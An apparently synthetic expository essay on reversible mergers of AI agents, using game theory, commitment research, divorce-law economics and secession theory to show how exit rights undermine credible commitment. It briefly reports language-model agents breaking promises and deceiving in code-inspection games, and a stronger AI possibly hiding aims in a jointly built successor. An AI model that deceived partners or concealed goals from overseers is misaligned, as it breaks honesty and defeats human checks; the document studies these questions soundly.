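# Reversible mergers of AI agents and the loss of credible commitment

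## What it means for AI agents to merge, and what being bound adds

In a merger of AI agents, a single agent would replace two or more agents that act for different people or groups. It would pursue an agreed combination of their goals and control their pooled resources. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly as a way for very capable systems to cooperate without having to police one another. No AI agents have yet merged in this sense, so the evidence consists of game theory, informal argument, experiments on related questions and analogy with the unions that people form.

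A merger can be permanent or it can let its members leave. A right to leave can protect members that misjudged each other or built the new agent badly. But much of what a merger is supposed to deliver comes from the members being unable to go back on the deal, and a member that can leave whenever it likes can do exactly that. Reversible mergers therefore raise the question of how much of the gain survives a right to leave, and on what terms.

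A *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an AI agent acts, and a *delegate* is an agent that acts for one principal. Suppose a shipping company and a port operator each have a delegate, and the two delegates negotiate over berths, fuel and schedules. After a merger, one agent runs both the ships and the berths and gives each firm's interests an agreed weight. The two firms still exist as the merger's members, but neither has its own delegate.

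### Trading and merging

Wei Dai's 2008 mailing-list post *trade or merge?* begins with two corporations that want to gain by working together. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, because managers and staff have their own aims and somebody has to monitor them for as long as the firm exists. Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, except that they can build a third AI whose only aim is the agreed mix of their goals. They can transfer all their information and physical assets to it without the ongoing cost of monitoring it.

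The mix is a weighted average. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. If the two AIs have utility functions U_A and U_B, the new one maximises

U_M = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that A secured in the bargaining beforehand. If the two also disagree about how likely various events are, Dai would average their prior beliefs as well.

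A merger is attractive because each original AI has to check only once that the agent being built will pursue the agreed function, whereas under a contract each party has to trust the other for as long as the contract runs. Dai thought this check much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. This has some merit, because an existing agent can show a visitor a false copy of its code, but both parties can watch a new agent being built from scratch. The two sides might agree on a design, build it at a site they both monitor, move resources across gradually and shut down the old agents at the end. A reversible merger omits the shutdown or keeps some way of undoing it.

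### Why two delegates defect and one merged agent does not

To *defect* is to take a private gain at the expense of a partner who kept to the deal. The port operator defects if it sells a berth it promised to hold, and the shipping company defects if it sends its ships to a cheaper port after the operator has dredged a channel for them. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. By convention, T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being defected on. The illustrative values here are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

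| Choices | A receives | B receives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the delegates meet once and choose separately. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, the same holds for B, and they end with 1 each although 3 each was available. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate changes none of the numbers. (Repeated dealings can change them, since a partner can punish tomorrow what a delegate does today.)

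A merged agent with equal weights chooses a whole row of the table instead of one side of a row, and the row with the highest average is mutual cooperation. It doesn't need to be persuaded to be trustworthy, because there is no second decision-maker left to exploit.

The merged agent's choice depends, however, on how it weights its members' payoffs. With weight w on A's payoff, the row in which A defects on B scores 5w and mutual cooperation scores 3, so the merged agent will sacrifice B once w rises above 0.6. In this example, it protects both members only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above that range B would do better to stay out and take the 1 that comes from mutual defection, and below it A would. The fairness of the result therefore still depends on the bargain the members strike before the merger, even though the merger settles who decides.

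Dai suggested that AIs able to modify themselves could skip the third agent. Each could rewrite itself to pursue the combined function, which "should work just as well" provided that somebody could verify and enforce the change. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a reason for doubt. They count a group as one agent when treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They construct a pair of agents that share a utility function but fail this test, because each only picks its best response to what the other is doing. As a simple illustration of how that can go wrong, suppose two agents both score 3 if both switch to a new schedule, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if only one switches. If both expect the old schedule, neither gains by switching alone, and they stay at 1. In the paper's pair, collective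 agency does appear once an agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Sharing goals removes the motive to cheat, but agents with common goals can still fail to act together. A single agent in control of all the assets avoids that difficulty.

### Where the gain comes from

A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own future choices, and it is credible when others have good reason to expect it to hold. Merging is an unusually thorough commitment because a member gives up the delegate that could have defected.

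Commitment is only one of the gains from a merger. The merged agent also knows what both delegates knew, spreads fixed costs over a larger operation, and no longer has to negotiate over every berth. None of these other gains requires the members to be bound. If the members could take their assets back tomorrow, the merged agent would still know both firms' schedules today, but it could not count on having the assets long enough to dredge a channel that pays off in ten years. *Commitment value* is the part of a merger's gain that exists only because the members cannot later act against the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is the whole gain, 2 for each member. In practice the two kinds of gain are not fully separate, because a member that expects its partner to leave will be slower to share what it knows.

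There is some evidence on how much binding helps AI agents, though none of it involves a merger. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents cross a small board by paying coloured chips for each square. On 60 of the 80 boards, at least one player could not reach the goal without the other's chips. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced the promises. Across six models, 32% of the promised payments were not made when due, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some of these payments failed because the agent lacked the chips, not because it had changed its mind. When the agents could instead negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum, closing about half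 of the gap to the maximum.

The agents stayed separate in both conditions, so the difference comes close to measuring the effect of binding alone, although the contract also gave them up to eight turns to discuss routes before the game began. The form of the contract mattered a great deal. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time under contracts in code, 61% with no contract, and only 46% when a judge model interpreted an agreement in ordinary language. Agents with a loosely worded contract tended to think it covered them and turned down trades they still needed. The experiment used 2025 models that each played against a copy of themselves, mostly once per board, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

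### Partners inside, rivals outside

A commitment has value only if others believe it, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a short review that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A merger has two audiences, which want different assurances. The partners want to know that no member will withdraw its assets at a bad moment or use what it has learned against them. A *rival*, meaning an agent or group outside the merger that deals or competes with it, wants to know what the merged agent will do and whether it will still exist to do it. For example, a competing port considering a price war cares whether the merged agent would sit one out, and a fuel supplier cares who will honour a ten-year contract.

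Dai's one-time check helps only the partners, because they supervised the construction. The rival did not, so it has to rely on what it can see from outside, and it may even be wrong to assume that it faces one actor. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country set a pollution level by vote, and tried to predict the results by modelling each country as a single agent. When countries used a voting scheme that charges each voter for the cost their vote imposes on others, the model cut prediction error by 95% compared with a baseline that ignored changes in citizens' preferences. With median voting, it cut the error by 89%. When each country followed a randomly chosen citizen, the model did worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a toy example, but it suggests that outsiders can reliably treat a group as a single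 agent only if the group combines its members' goals in an orderly way.

### Other ways for AI systems to bind themselves

Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys several mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to make credible commitments, including merging.

It belongs with *transparent designs*, where agents can inspect each other's workings. The formal version is program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. Inspection has its own loopholes. An agent can alter its code afterward, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper, cites experiments in which language-model agents in such games both cooperated and deceived.

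Agents that cannot read each other could instead use *arbitrators*. Several agents would jointly build a far more capable system and let it judge whether each means to keep its word. The arbitrator would have to keep growing as the agents did, and the resources it required might use up the gains from their deals. A variant that needs fewer resources relies on networks of partial trust. If A and C both trust B, B vouches for each to the other.

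*Automatic devices* respond to events in a fixed way that anyone can understand. Leskelä's example is the Soviet system that was presumably meant to launch a nuclear retaliation in response to sensor input, with minimal human involvement. Such devices suit simple threats better than detailed agreements, and they work poorly when something unexpected happens.

*Delegation* means appointing someone whose incentives differ from one's own. For example, owners can reward a manager for staying in a market regardless of profit, so that a newcomer expects a fight. This works only if the newcomer believes that the manager's incentives are what the owners claim.

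*Repetition* gives an agent a reason to protect its reputation, but a patient agent can be honest while the stakes are small and defect when they become large. Wyse and colleagues point out that AI agents may also have no stable reputation to lose, because people can start and stop them at will.

Leskelä also noticed that a partner in a cooperative deal has good reason to help verify a commitment, while the target of a threat has none. Verification usually takes effort from both sides, so a merged agent should find it easier to convince its own members that it will share fairly than to convince a rival that it will retaliate.

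For the agents that companies deploy now, the 2026 framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends smart contracts, which are programs that execute an agreement automatically, and reputation systems tied to a persistent identity. It also recommends cancellation windows for high-value commitments and a principal's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. Practical guidance already combines binding commitments with ways to back out, though for transactions far smaller than a merger.

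### Whether AI agents could merge at all

The discussion so far assumes that two agents' goals can be extracted and combined, which is easier to imagine for utility functions on paper than for present-day AI systems. These systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are spread through billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. The sceptical forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

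Gatlen's *AI 2027 response* applies the doubt to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which rival American and Chinese AIs jointly build a successor whose values blend theirs. Gatlen objects that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and puts the chance that extracting and transplanting them accurately would take more than a year at about 90%, a figure Gatlen labels as intuition. The other objection seems to me harder to answer, and it applies directly to Dai's one-time check. If one AI is much more capable than the other, the weaker one cannot tell whether the stronger is hiding something in the design. Like a used-car buyer, it will discount the offer for what it cannot see, perhaps so much that the two cannot agree on a deal.

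Defenders of merging reply to the point about architecture that the parties need not write their goals down as formulas. They could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Any AIs whose goals separate cleanly in this way could merge, cooperate better and outcompete the rest if they were nearly as capable, but nobody has shown that they would be. Leskelä allows for something similar over a longer period, in which early systems would be opaque and poor at committing, and later ones might redesign themselves to be legible because being legible is an advantage. Another obstacle, raised in Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, is that an agent humans can shut down or redirect could hardly merge with one they cannot.

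Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate with each other far better than people do, but he doubts that merging will matter soon. He argues that current AIs cannot merge and that the ability to coordinate grows gradually. People would therefore see agency concentrating in fewer systems well before it became extreme, and they would hand over control when AIs coordinated only modestly better than humans. Until then, law, compromise and trade would keep serving agents with separate values, because even the strong usually find that they lose less this way than by fighting.

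One reply was that engineers routinely merge AI models by combining the weights of two networks, and that two developers could also pool their data and computing power to train a joint model. Barnett answered that he meant one agent that pursues the combined values of two, which *Values handshakes* describes as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. He doubted that combining weights reliably produces such an agent, and he is surely right. Blending two sets of weights may blend their skills, but it gives the parties no way to choose a 60:40 mixture of goals or to confirm that they got one.

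Barnett's critics are right that we can infer little about later agents from the fact that today's models cannot do this, and that gradual progress can still end in a single agent. But if Barnett is right that progress will be gradual, the first mergers would happen when the parties could only partly check their joint successor, which would give them an obvious reason to ask for a way out.

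## How a right to leave brings defection back

A *standing exit right*, the most generous kind, lets a member leave a merger at any time, for any reason, at no charge. Even when the merger benefits everyone, a member may do best by staying only until the most profitable moment to leave. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show when this happens.

### The condition for staying

Suppose the shipping company and the port operator merge their delegates, and the merged agent cooperates for both, so each firm gets R = 3 a year. One year, just after the port operator has paid for a channel to suit its partner's ships, the shipping company takes back control of its ships without warning and sends them somewhere cheaper, getting T = 5 that year. After that, each firm has its own delegate again, neither trusts the other, and each gets P = 1 a year.

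Whether this pays depends on how much the shipping company cares about later years. The *discount factor*, written δ, is how much a payoff next period is worth relative to the same payoff now, between 0 and 1. A member that stays for good receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and a member that leaves by surprise receives

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both by (1 − δ) and rearrange, and staying turns out to be at least as good as leaving when

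δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 with the illustrative payoffs. At δ = 0.6, staying is worth 7.5 and leaving 6.5. At δ = 0.4, staying is worth 5 and leaving about 5.7.

The condition assumes that the port operator never takes the shipping company back. A more forgiving partner makes leaving more attractive. If the two resume the merger after one bad year, the shipping company gains 2 in the year it leaves and loses 2 in the next, so any member that discounts the future at all does better by leaving. The discount factor must also account for the chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. A member with a δ of 0.9 that expects the trade to have only a 50% chance of surviving each year should act as if its δ were 0.45, which is too low to keep it in the merger.

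Two delegates that never merged could instead agree to cooperate until one of them defects, and to defect forever after that. Each compares getting 3 in every period with getting 5 once and 1 thereafter, which is the same comparison as before and gives the same threshold. No harsher punishment could lower the threshold, because a delegate that always defects gets at least 1 in every period, whatever its partner does. If δ is 0.5 or more, the delegates can cooperate without merging, and if δ is lower, a freely reversible merger breaks up at the first good opportunity. Such a merger therefore adds no commitment value in either case, whereas a permanent one gives each member 3 in every period at any δ.

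A reversible merger may still help delegates coordinate. Patient delegates can cooperate, but they can also settle into mutual defection if each expects the other to defect. Merging starts them off cooperating, and this benefit lasts only as long as each member prefers staying to leaving.

### When leaving amounts to defecting

Some departures are not betrayals, though the argument so far has treated them all that way. Suppose the shipping company announces that it is leaving, honours the berths it has booked, and both firms take back what they put in. It then gets 1 a year instead of 3. It has taken nothing from its partner, and it would do this only if the merger had stopped serving it, which is the situation an exit right is for. A free right to leave brings defection back only when leaving gives the leaver something that an orderly separation would not. That can happen in three ways.

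The leaver gains from surprise because it acts before the others can respond. The shipping company can get the payoff of 5 only because the port operator has already spent its money and needs time to find other customers. The "period" in the condition is the time this takes. If the shipping company discounts future payoffs by 10% a year and the port operator needs one year to recover, δ is 0.9 and the shipping company does better to stay. If the channel suits only the shipping company's vessels and the port operator needs seven years to recover, δ falls to about 0.48 and the shipping company does better to leave. A right to leave can therefore be harmless when members can redeploy their assets within days, but ruinous when they build something like the channel.

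A member can gain even by leaving openly if it takes part of the pool with it. It loses R − P = 2 a year for ever, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) today. It therefore leaves if what it takes is worth more than 4 at a δ of 0.5, or more than 20 at a δ of 0.9. Members can list ships and berths in advance and return them to their owners, but they can't return knowledge. During the merger, the merged agent knew the port operator's costs and its other customers' contracts. If the shipping company's new delegate inherits that memory, it will bargain better against its old partner. If that raises the company's payoff after leaving from 1 to 2, the δ needed to deter a surprise exit rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

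Two members may merge before either knows which will be better placed, and the better placed one may leave once it finds out. Patience does not prevent this. If the shipping company discovers that it could earn 4 a year alone, against 3 inside the merger, it will leave whatever its δ. This is also defection, because the port operator would have had to share if it had been the better placed one.

### Gains that hold a merger together

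A merger can survive without a bond. The comparison with separate delegates held R at 3 in both cases, which left out the gains from merging that don't depend on commitment. Suppose these gains are worth g, the *integration gain*, to each member in each period. How much g helps to keep members in the merger depends on when a member who leaves loses it. The table gives the lowest δ at which a member stays, using the same illustrative payoffs.

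| Integration gain g | Leaver loses g at once | Leaver keeps g for the period in which it leaves | Leaver keeps g for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A gain of 2 is enough to keep even a member that cares nothing for the future if leaving means losing the gain, because staying and leaving then both yield 5 immediately. If the member can take the gain with it, a gain of any size doesn't help hold the merger together.

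The last column deserves more attention for AI agents than for firms. A company that leaves a joint venture has to rebuild the planning department it shared, but a member that leaves a merged agent might run a copy of that agent, with everything it learned about scheduling, on its own assets. The only gains certain to end when a member leaves are those from operating both sets of assets together, such as sending a late ship to a berth that happens to be free.

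Members can also build this kind of dependence deliberately. The early members of the European Union merged their trade policy, then competition regulation and, for some of them, a currency. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, recounts that one explicit aim was to become so dependent on each other that conflict would be less thinkable. It suggests that rival powers could do the same by centralising the functions they now duplicate. However, the paper is mainly about a kind of deal that gains from integration would struggle to protect.

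### Leaving after the winner is known

In the Forethought paper's central example, the United States and China each think they have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2. Its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble, is therefore 10² = 100 units. If the two powers agree beforehand to split everything evenly, each gets 5,000.

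These figures come from an illustration in which the powers sign a treaty and do not merge. But suppose their delegates merged on an even split, and each power kept the right to leave at any time. Later, one power learns that it could win outright. It would get 5,000 units by staying, a utility of about 3.7, and 10,000 by leaving, a utility of 4. It leaves, and its partner ends up with 1 unit. Both powers can foresee this when they sign, so the merger is worth exactly as much to each of them as the gamble was, 100 units. The exit right, which each might have wanted for its own protection, removes 98% of the deal's value to each of them.

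A leader does not leave the merger at the first good news, because it prefers a half share to going it alone until it is nearly sure of winning. Its certainty equivalent for going it alone rises with its chance of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | Going alone is worth | Leader prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | the even split |
| 90% | 3,981 | the even split |
| 95% | 6,310 | to leave |
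| 99% | 9,120 | to leave |

On Forethought's figures, the leader does better by leaving once its chance of winning passes about 92%. A merger with free exit could therefore survive large shifts in the odds, but a race of this kind ends with one side at 100%. The merger's value beforehand is the same whether the leader leaves as soon as it passes 92% or waits until it is certain to win. Each side's expected utility outside the merger is four times its chance of winning. If both sides revise the odds only when they learn something, the odds they expect tomorrow are, on average, today's odds. So each still expects a utility of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is again equivalent to 100 units, provided that one of them eventually leaves.

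The size of the loss depends heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. A party that values each unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, the same as an even split, so it would lose nothing if the winner could leave. In a milder example from Forethought, two agents each have an even chance of holding 100 units or 25, and when one holds 100 the other holds 25. If they value resources by their square root, the gamble is worth 56.25 units and an even split 62.5, so letting the winner leave would destroy only a tenth of the value. The gap between 100 and about 5,000 units in the earlier example arises when the prize is enormous and the losing side keeps almost nothing, and many mergers would have less at stake.

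Forethought recognises that a party confident of winning would have a strong reason to defect, and looks for ways to turn the deal into repeated play. For example, the two sides could grow in proportion, each retaliating against small breaches by the other. Forethought says this works only if each side can observe the other's resources, growth stays balanced enough that no single defection is decisive, and both sides are patient. The treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections to observe each side's weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both sides vulnerable so that neither could profit from striking first. But once a member has won decisively, the balance is gone and nobody is left to impose the punishment P that the stay-or-leave condition depends on.

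A merged agent could preserve the balance better than two separate powers can, since it controls both sides' resources and can develop them together. How much this helps depends on what a member is entitled to take when it leaves. If each member gets back its original assets as they now stand, the member whose assets have grown more has a strong reason to leave. If every leaver gets an equal share of the pool, that member gains nothing by leaving, but this rule works only while someone can enforce it.

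### Why members hold back

The right to leave can harm members even if nobody uses it. Suppose dredging the channel costs the port operator 4 and then earns it 1 a year, starting next year, as long as the shipping company stays. At a δ of 0.9 those earnings are worth 9, so the port operator dredges. If it thinks there is a 20% chance each year that its partner will leave, they are worth only about 2.6, so it doesn't. Dredging stops being worthwhile once the port operator puts the yearly chance of departure above roughly 11%, even if the shipping company has no intention of leaving.

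Holding back makes the merger less valuable but can also make it more stable. When members contribute less, anyone who leaves has less to take, and the temptation to leave may shrink faster than the reward for staying. If caution cuts R from 3 to 2.5 and T from 5 to 3, the threshold falls to (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 1) = 0.25. A merger with a free exit right may therefore last for years because its members never put much into it, and an observer who counted only departures would wrongly conclude that the right had done no harm.

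Members that can't promise to stay might instead deliberately invest more, so that their future selves would lose too much by leaving. This works only for investments that make staying more valuable to the member who might leave. A deeper channel ties the shipping company to the port if its ships can use no other, but if the dredging only ties up the port operator's money, it commits the operator rather than the shipping company.

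### What happened when divorce became easier

Economists have studied the exit rules of marriage more closely than those of any other human union, and the evidence bears mainly on holding back. Before the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved that the other was at fault. Between 1967 and 1978, 29 states adopted unrestricted unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end the marriage on demand.

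Stevenson (2006), in *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, used the timing of these changes to test whether couples invested less in marriages that either spouse could leave. Economists call children, a spouse's degree or a division of labour at home marriage-specific capital because they lose value, or end up with one spouse, when the marriage ends. Using about 330,000 observations from the 1970 and 1980 censuses, she compared how couples' behaviour changed in states that altered their laws and in states that did not. Experts had promoted the reforms as routine legal updates and newspapers hardly covered them, so it is less likely that states changed the law because couples there had already changed their behaviour.

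She looked only at people in the first two years of a first marriage, because they have had little time to divorce and drop out of the sample. Bad marriages end sooner under the new laws, so the older couples who remain will look more committed even if nobody has changed their behaviour. With all her controls included, unilateral divorce had the following effects.

| Newlywed couples | Average share | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
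|---|---|---|---|
| One spouse works while the other studies | 10% | −0.9 | about −10% |
| Both spouses work full time | 25% | +2.0 | +8% |
| Wife has a job | 52% | +2.4 | +5% |
| Couple has a child | 31% | −2.4 | −8% |
| Couple owns its home | 31% | +0.2 | none detectable |

The schooling result fits the theory best. A spouse who pays for a partner's degree makes an investment that the partner can keep after leaving, and the partner can no longer credibly promise to return the favour. The employment figures also fit if they reflect couples specialising less, with neither spouse willing to give up a career for a household that might dissolve.

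Home ownership is the exception, and the effect of unilateral divorce on it depended on what each spouse could take away. Ownership fell by 4.6 points in states that divided property by whose name was on the title. It rose by 1.8 points where judges divided property as they thought fair and by 2.6 points where the law treated it as belonging to both. One explanation, from *Collateralized Marriage* (Lafortune and Low 2023), is that the marriage contract requires joint assets to be divided on divorce, so a house can insure the lower-earning spouse and make up for some of the lost commitment. An abstract of their 2020 version reports that couples with better access to such assets did specialise more. However, only four title-based states changed their divorce law in Stevenson's data, and in those states support for a studying spouse rose slightly, which the theory does not predict.

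Stevenson's 2007 journal article reaches the same overall conclusion, that unilateral divorce reduced every kind of marriage-specific investment she considered except home ownership. But some of the investments may have been postponed rather than abandoned. Her comparison also can't separate changes in how couples behaved from changes in who married, because easier exit may encourage people to enter riskier marriages. Stevenson (2008), in *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply*, found that unilateral divorce brought more unmarried as well as married women into the labour force, so the rise in working wives can't all be due to couples specialising less within marriage. The fall in births is also disputed. Fahn and Rees (2014), in *Household Relational Contracts for Marriage, Fertility and Divorce*, cite work by Alesina and Giuliano in which fertility among newly married couples rose after the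 reforms.

The effects are also modest. A large change in the right to leave shifted these investments by a tenth or less. One reason may be that leaving a marriage was still expensive and involved lawyers, courts and children. Affection and reputation also hold spouses together, and AI delegates might have neither. For both reasons, a standing exit right could matter more in a merger of AI agents than it did in American marriages, though nobody has data on that.

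Bargaining can keep partners together when one has a right to leave, but it does not restore the investment that the right discourages. Becker, Landes and Michael argued in 1977 that spouses who can bargain easily will stay together whenever staying is worth more to the two of them combined, whatever the law allows, because the one who wants to stay can pay the other to remain. Some economists therefore doubted that divorce law could matter at all. By the same reasoning, the port operator could pay the shipping company not to leave. But once the channel has been dredged, the shipping company can demand part of its value as the price of staying, and a port operator that expects this will be slower to dredge. In a marriage, the same expectation can leave a degree unfunded even if the couple stays together.

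Matouschek and Rasul (2008), in *The Economics of the Marriage Contract*, set out three formal theories of why people marry, in which marriage brings a benefit of its own, serves as a commitment device, or signals something to the partner. In each theory, a lower cost of divorce changes the risk of divorce for couples already married and also changes which couples marry. They then used individual marriage and divorce certificates, treating each state's switch to unilateral divorce as a one-time, permanent fall in the cost of leaving, and concluded that commitment was the dominant reason to marry. The commitment theory is close to the stay-or-leave condition with a cost of leaving added. As Fahn and Rees describe it, the threat of punishment keeps the spouses cooperating, and divorce costs make that cooperation easier to sustain.

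This evidence, too, depends partly on how people chose whom to marry, and researchers disagree about that. Wolfers found that the rise in divorce faded within a decade, which many took to mean that marriages formed under the new laws were sounder. Shen (2018), however, in *Marriage, Divorce and Sorting*, followed marriages by the year they began and found that couples who married after the reform were about 7% more likely to divorce within nine years than couples the reform never touched. For couples who had married before it, the figure was 2%. Shen argues that easy exit led to worse matches as well as faster separations. If the same held for AI agents, those that could leave freely might choose their partners less carefully, and early failures would be weak evidence about mergers in general.

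Fahn and Rees warn against concluding that leaving should be hard. In their model, higher divorce costs can support more cooperation and more children, but they also keep couples together after the match has gone bad. If that loss outweighs the gain in commitment, the couple will live together instead of marrying, because separating then costs much less.

Blasutto and Kozlov (2020), in *(Changing) Marriage and Cohabitation Patterns in the US*, found that after unilateral divorce was introduced, single people became more likely to live together than to marry, and new cohabitations lasted longer. The abstract of *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024), posted by Marginal Revolution, reports that people also became more likely to marry someone like themselves. In the paper's estimated model, most of the change comes from less risk sharing and cooperation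 within marriage. Risk sharing is the gain that disappeared when the winner could leave with 10,000 units. Couples who can't count on it have less reason to prefer marriage to living together, just as two delegates have less reason to prefer a merger to a trade agreement when either can leave.

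## Leaving as a threat and as a protection inside the merger

A member can benefit from a right to leave without using it. It can threaten to go unless its partners give it more than the agreed share, and a weak member can use the same threat to resist a strong one that tries to rewrite the deal. Most of the theory comes from work on federations, where the members are states or regions and leaving means secession.

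### Threats and bluffs

In the running example, the shipping company and the port operator each get 3 a year in the merger and 1 a year alone. Suppose the shipping company claims that another port has made it a better offer, and says it will leave unless its share rises to 4, which would reduce the port operator's share to 2. If the port operator refuses, it falls to 1 if the claim is true and keeps 3 if the claim is a bluff. On these illustrative figures, the port operator does better to give way whenever it thinks the claim is more likely true than false. The shipping company may have no offer, and it can make the same claim again next year.

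The bluff works only because the port operator can't check the claim. If it knew that the shipping company would earn 1 alone, it could ignore the threat, because leaving would cost the shipping company 2 a year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against writing a right to secede into a constitution. In *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), he argued that such a right would inflame factional struggles, leave less room for compromise, raise the stakes of everyday decisions and create "dangers of blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation". He thought that federalism, checks and balances, entrenched rights and courts could meet the legitimate grievances behind secession movements with less disruption.

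His point about everyday decisions applies to a merged agent too. If two ships want the same berth, an agent that follows the agreed weights gives it to the ship that would lose more by waiting. An agent whose members can leave must also consider which of them is closer to leaving. Over many such decisions, the weights shift towards the member that has the better outside option or is better at bluffing.

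Law & Liberty's *The Case for Exit Rights Federalism* is an advocate's essay, but it has a fair reply to the worry that a right to leave invites blackmail. Leaving is all or nothing and expensive, so a region that threatens it over every quarrel soon loses credibility. A region that lives on subsidies can't credibly threaten to leave at all, because it would be poorer alone. A veto would suit blackmail much better, since a member can use it on one issue after another while risking almost nothing. The essay notes that parties clearly favouring near-term independence had won an absolute majority of votes in only one region of the rich democracies, Scotland, and that voters there rejected independence in the 2014 referendum.

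That reply is weakest where the parties can't see each other's alternatives. Anesi (2012) modelled a government that knows more than the minority's leader about what separation would bring. Because the government has a motive to mislead, secession becomes the only equilibrium outcome, even when both sides could gain from a compromise. Anesi also found that the majority may commit beforehand to rules protecting the minority, so that the majority can no longer bluff.

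A merged AI agent would know more than either firm because it would know both firms' costs and customers. Each firm would also have given up its own agent, which might have worked out how the firm would fare alone. If the port operator suspects that its partner influences the merged agent, it has no reason to believe the agent's forecast that leaving would be ruinous. The operator may then leave even though a better offer would have kept it.

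### A right that depends on the others

A written right to leave matters only if it changes what people do. In *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) asked how words in a constitution could do that. Their model has three units that produce more together than apart and divide the product in fixed shares. In each period the first unit can try to secede, and each of the others then decides whether to punish it, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. If both punish, the federation survives, the first unit gets a reduced share for that period, and the game repeats. If either refuses, the federation dissolves for good.

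Suppose each of the three units produces 1 alone and together they produce 4.5, of which the first gets 0.9 and the others get 1.8 each. Punishment would cut the first unit's share to 0.45 for one period. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

| The first unit | Total value to it today |
|---|---|
| stays | 9 |
| leaves and the others let it go | 10 |
| tries to leave and the others punish it | 8.55 |

The disadvantaged unit leaves if it expects the others to let it go and stays if it expects punishment. The other two each gain if they punish together, since the federation is worth 18 to each of them and independence only 10, but neither gains by punishing alone. So the same payoffs support two equilibria, one in which the disadvantaged unit leaves unharmed and one in which it stays on bad terms. Chen and Ordeshook concluded that a clause allowing or forbidding secession can settle which one occurs,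 because it shapes what each unit expects of the others. They added that this shows only how a clause could matter, since religion, for example, might coordinate people just as well.

In a merger with many members, an exit clause could have the same effect by making it harder for the others to agree to obstruct a leaver. In a merger of two, the remaining member decides alone whether to obstruct, so there is less coordination for a clause to affect.

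Chen and Ordeshook held the shares fixed, so they could not determine whether a right to secede would force the others to offer fairer shares. They named that as an open question.

### Limits on what the stronger side can take

James Buchanan and Roger Faith had approached the same question through taxation in 1987. They treated secession as "internal exit", in which a group leaves the state without moving, and argued that the prospect of it limits how much a ruling group can take from everyone else. For example, a region that could supply its own public services for 30 would not accept a tax of 40 for the same services. Rota Graziosi (2003) pointed out that they had neglected the effect of separation on markets, and so on private incomes. That effect loosens the limit, because a region that would also lose 15 in trade by seceding will pay up to 45.

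The same holds inside a merger. The port operator could divert almost 2 a year from the shipping company before it became worthwhile for the shipping company to leave. A right to leave provides less protection when the merger produces more.

A majority that fears a break-up may do more than make the minority a single offer. *Voting under the Threat of Secession* models secession crises and finds an equilibrium in which voters choose a government biased in the minority's favour. Similarly, merging agents could give the member most likely to leave a larger weight in the merged agent's goals from the start.

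Bordignon and Brusco (2001), in *Optimal secession rules*, found that agreed rules for secession are best once a federation has broken down, because the members can separate without fighting over how. Before then, the rules may do harm if they make a break-up more likely and the members benefit from the federation looking permanent. Suppose each member loses 2 in an orderly separation and 10 in an improvised one, and that writing the rules raises the chance of separation from 5% to 15%. Each member's expected loss from separation is then 0.3 with rules and 0.5 without. A merger that gains more than 0.2 per member from looking permanent does better without the rules.

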